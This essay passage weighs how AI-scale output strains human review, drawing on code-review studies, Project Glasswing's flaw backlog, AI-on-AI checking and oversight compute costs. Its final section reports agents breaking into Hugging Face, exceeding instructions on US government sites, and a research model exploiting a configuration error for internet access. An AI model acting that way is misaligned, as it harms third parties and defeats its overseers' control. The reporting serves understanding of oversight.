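Software is a good place to test the argument, because many companies have a second programmer review each change before it goes into a product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI, with no limit on tokens. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026, comparing each developer's output before and after they began using AI.

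The company reached its target after ten months. Average monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026.

| Measure | Before the surge | At its height |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Changes that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
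| Changes that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more changes than before, but not enough to keep up with the growing volume. If the percentages apply to the same periods as the volumes, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many changes, while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The extra reviews were also less thorough, since the typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without comment as before.

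He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the old reviewing added little. But these measures would miss a flaw that nobody has noticed yet, and the study covers one company that was unusually keen on AI. The developers had also asked for these changes and wanted to use them, so people may check background work even less.

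*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) comes closer to the case of many copies. It examines code in public projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, although that gap disappears when the results are weighted by individual contributor. For people who operate fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30 per cent. Fleets can't fully explain that low rate, because reviewers had looked at only about half of the same people's changes in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

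Speeding up production also has less effect on finished output when people still handle other steps. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers with records of their AI use, and compared developers who adopted a tool with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes by 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140 per cent, and autonomous agents brought it to 180 per cent. Released software rose by only 30 per cent, according to *Code vs. ship*, a summary of the paper by the asset manager Robeco. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

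They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 is low. If the two matter equally at the start, a standard formula for output with this elasticity is:

output = (½ × AI effort⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI and human effort both start at one unit, raising AI effort to 2.8 units while human effort stays the same increases output by 24 per cent. Unlimited AI effort would increase it by only 26 per cent. These figures assume that AI and human effort have equal weight, and human effort includes deciding what to build and when to release it as well as checking. Still, by this estimate, a company has little reason to add copies indefinitely without adding people.

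Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026) give an example of proper checking in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*. They ran agents on their own small computer and had them repair, tune and build models of electrical equipment. A separate program tested every result, whatever the agent reported. In one set of 48 attempts to build a model, a local AI succeeded once and returned the empty template 26 times.

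Even in that set, each success used only about 2.3 kilowatt-hours of electricity, including the failed attempts. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is 46 cents, less than a minute's pay for a worker earning $30 an hour. Li and colleagues call labour the largest cost, because someone has to write and calibrate a test for each new type of task. They add that "no meter records" it, so this is their judgment rather than a measurement.

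A test is mostly a one-off cost, so it adds less per run to repetitive background work than to small, varied errands. A test that takes 40 hours to write at $30 an hour adds $12 per run if the task runs 100 times, but only 7 cents per run if the task is a check that runs every half hour for a year.

### Finding software flaws faster than people can fix them

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which it and about 50 partners use Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for security flaws. This is the largest known case of copies looking for problems that nobody had reported. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports more than 10,000 serious flaws found in about a month, and says that progress now depends on how quickly people can verify, disclose and fix them.

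Part of the search covered open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. The table uses figures from Anthropic's update, as quoted by skybrian (2026) in *Project Glasswing* and by the technology site devtake. It also includes the company's 22 May count of reports and fixes, which appeared on a security mailing list run by Openwall (2026).

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
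| Found, by the model's own estimate | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Assessed in detail | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Reported to maintainers, at any severity | 1,596 |
| Fixed | 97 |

About 91 per cent of the assessed findings were real, compared with 1 per cent in the opening example. Flaws are easier to confirm than most alerts because a tester can often reproduce the failure. The backlog still formed because a real finding takes more work than a false one. If each flaw took one person a working day to confirm, report and fix, all 23,019 would take about 100 years of full-time work.

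The cost of a finding therefore says little about the cost of safer software. Suppose a search costs $100 for each flaw that a model reports:

cost per fixed flaw = cost per reported flaw ÷ share that are real ÷ share that maintainers fix

With 91 per cent of findings real, each real flaw costs $110 to find. Only 6 per cent of the reported flaws have been fixed, so the search cost per fix is about $1,800, excluding any pay for the maintainer. Halving the price of tokens would halve that figure but would not lead to more fixes.

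That 6 per cent comes from a project less than two months old, and it should rise as maintainers work through the reports. Some maintainers were already overwhelmed. Several, who had also received many poor AI-written reports from other people, asked Anthropic to slow down so that they had time to design fixes.

The security expert Schneier (2026) was more suspicious in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He found it strange that maintainers had fixed so few of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Keeping unfixed flaws secret is normal, because publishing them would help attackers, but it prevents outsiders from checking the claims. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, later examined the flaws Anthropic had made public and found that the model's severity ratings differed from the maintainers' and that 18 of the flaws already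 had fixes when Anthropic reported them.

Organisations with paid staff did better. *AI Found 10,000 Flaws. Can You Patch Them?* reports that version 150 of Mozilla's Firefox browser included 271 fixes, compared with about 25 in a normal release. According to devtake, users of Anthropic's Claude Security fixed 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A company that scans its own code can decide in advance how many findings its staff can handle, but volunteers can't control how many reports they receive.

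Even after developers write a fix, it may not reach users. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, while testing the company's defences. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem. They did not release a new version then, so most users didn't get the correction.

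### Paying AI to check AI

If people are the bottleneck, a company can have AI read the alerts first. In the opening example, suppose a second model correctly dismisses 95 per cent of the false alarms and keeps nine of the ten real ones. People then receive 59 alerts a day instead of 1,010, which one or two employees can handle. At 21 cents per alert, the second model costs about $212 a day and saves over $4,700 in staff time. The company saves money overall if the one real problem the model dismisses each day costs less than about $4,500.

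The saving is smaller if the second model shares the first one's weights and so makes many of the same mistakes. If the second model dismissed only half of the false alarms, reading the remaining 509 alerts would still take about 11 people.

Shared mistakes can also give a company false confidence. In the model by Catalini and colleagues, cheap AI checks make a growing share of the work look verified, while mistakes common to the AI that does the work and the AI that checks it go unnoticed. AI reviewed 84 per cent of changes at the company in the code review study, which could equally be an example of this problem or of AI checks working well. He and colleagues note that research on the quality of automated reviewers has barely begun.

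*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey of developers in which 89 per cent said they check whether an AI's comments on a proposed change are valid. Only 13 to 23 per cent had let AI write review comments on its own, while 39 to 46 per cent had used it to draft comments that a person then handled. AI comments may save reviewers some searching, but they also give reviewers more to check.

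OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's most capable models takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored, with wide variation between tasks. This is one of the few published figures for AI oversight at scale. The company uses a form of cascade, and its staff handle the most serious alerts. If all work needed the same level of oversight, a fixed stock of chips could run about a sixth fewer copies than it could without monitoring.

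A sixth is a modest loss compared with the uncertainty in any estimate of how many copies the hardware can run. But it covers only checking whether OpenAI's agents do something harmful or forbidden. Checking whether their forecasts or ideas are any good would take additional resources.

### Tasks that read and tasks that act

When a copy only reads and reports, a mistake wastes someone's time or leaves a problem undetected. A copy that can also send messages, move money or change software may do damage before anyone checks its work. If the company in the opening example let its copies block every suspicious payment, and each wrongly blocked payment cost $40 in lost business, 1,000 false alarms a day would cost it $40,000, compared with about $5,000 for paying people to check first.

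A copy can't always wait for a person. A thief who needs ten minutes to empty an account may finish before an employee reaches the alert. A company could let the copy delay a payment for an hour while a person decides whether to cancel it. Similarly, the landlord's copy can write any number of letters as long as only the landlord can send them.

Long tasks often also need human help before they finish. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks at OpenAI that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

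In 2026 unattended agents also took actions that nobody had authorised. In July, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet until it had secured them. It also paused some training for two weeks.

A second pause followed in September. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing that agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. In one case, agents found public information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI later said the more direct cause was that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company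 stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped all tool use by them, except for work needed to deal with the problem.

Those agents were on the government websites to gather and distribute information, so a task that sounds like reading can still lead to an action. Telling a copy only to read protects less well than making it unable to do anything else.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had sent teams of agents to look for weaknesses in its systems and fixed what they found. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, also found weaknesses in its internal safeguards during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI says it has fixed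 those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access. If companies applied the same restriction to background copies, a copy could still read stored server logs or revise the bakery's forecast using figures from another program. But it could not look for cheaper holiday routes or watch a rival's website unless another program fetched the pages.
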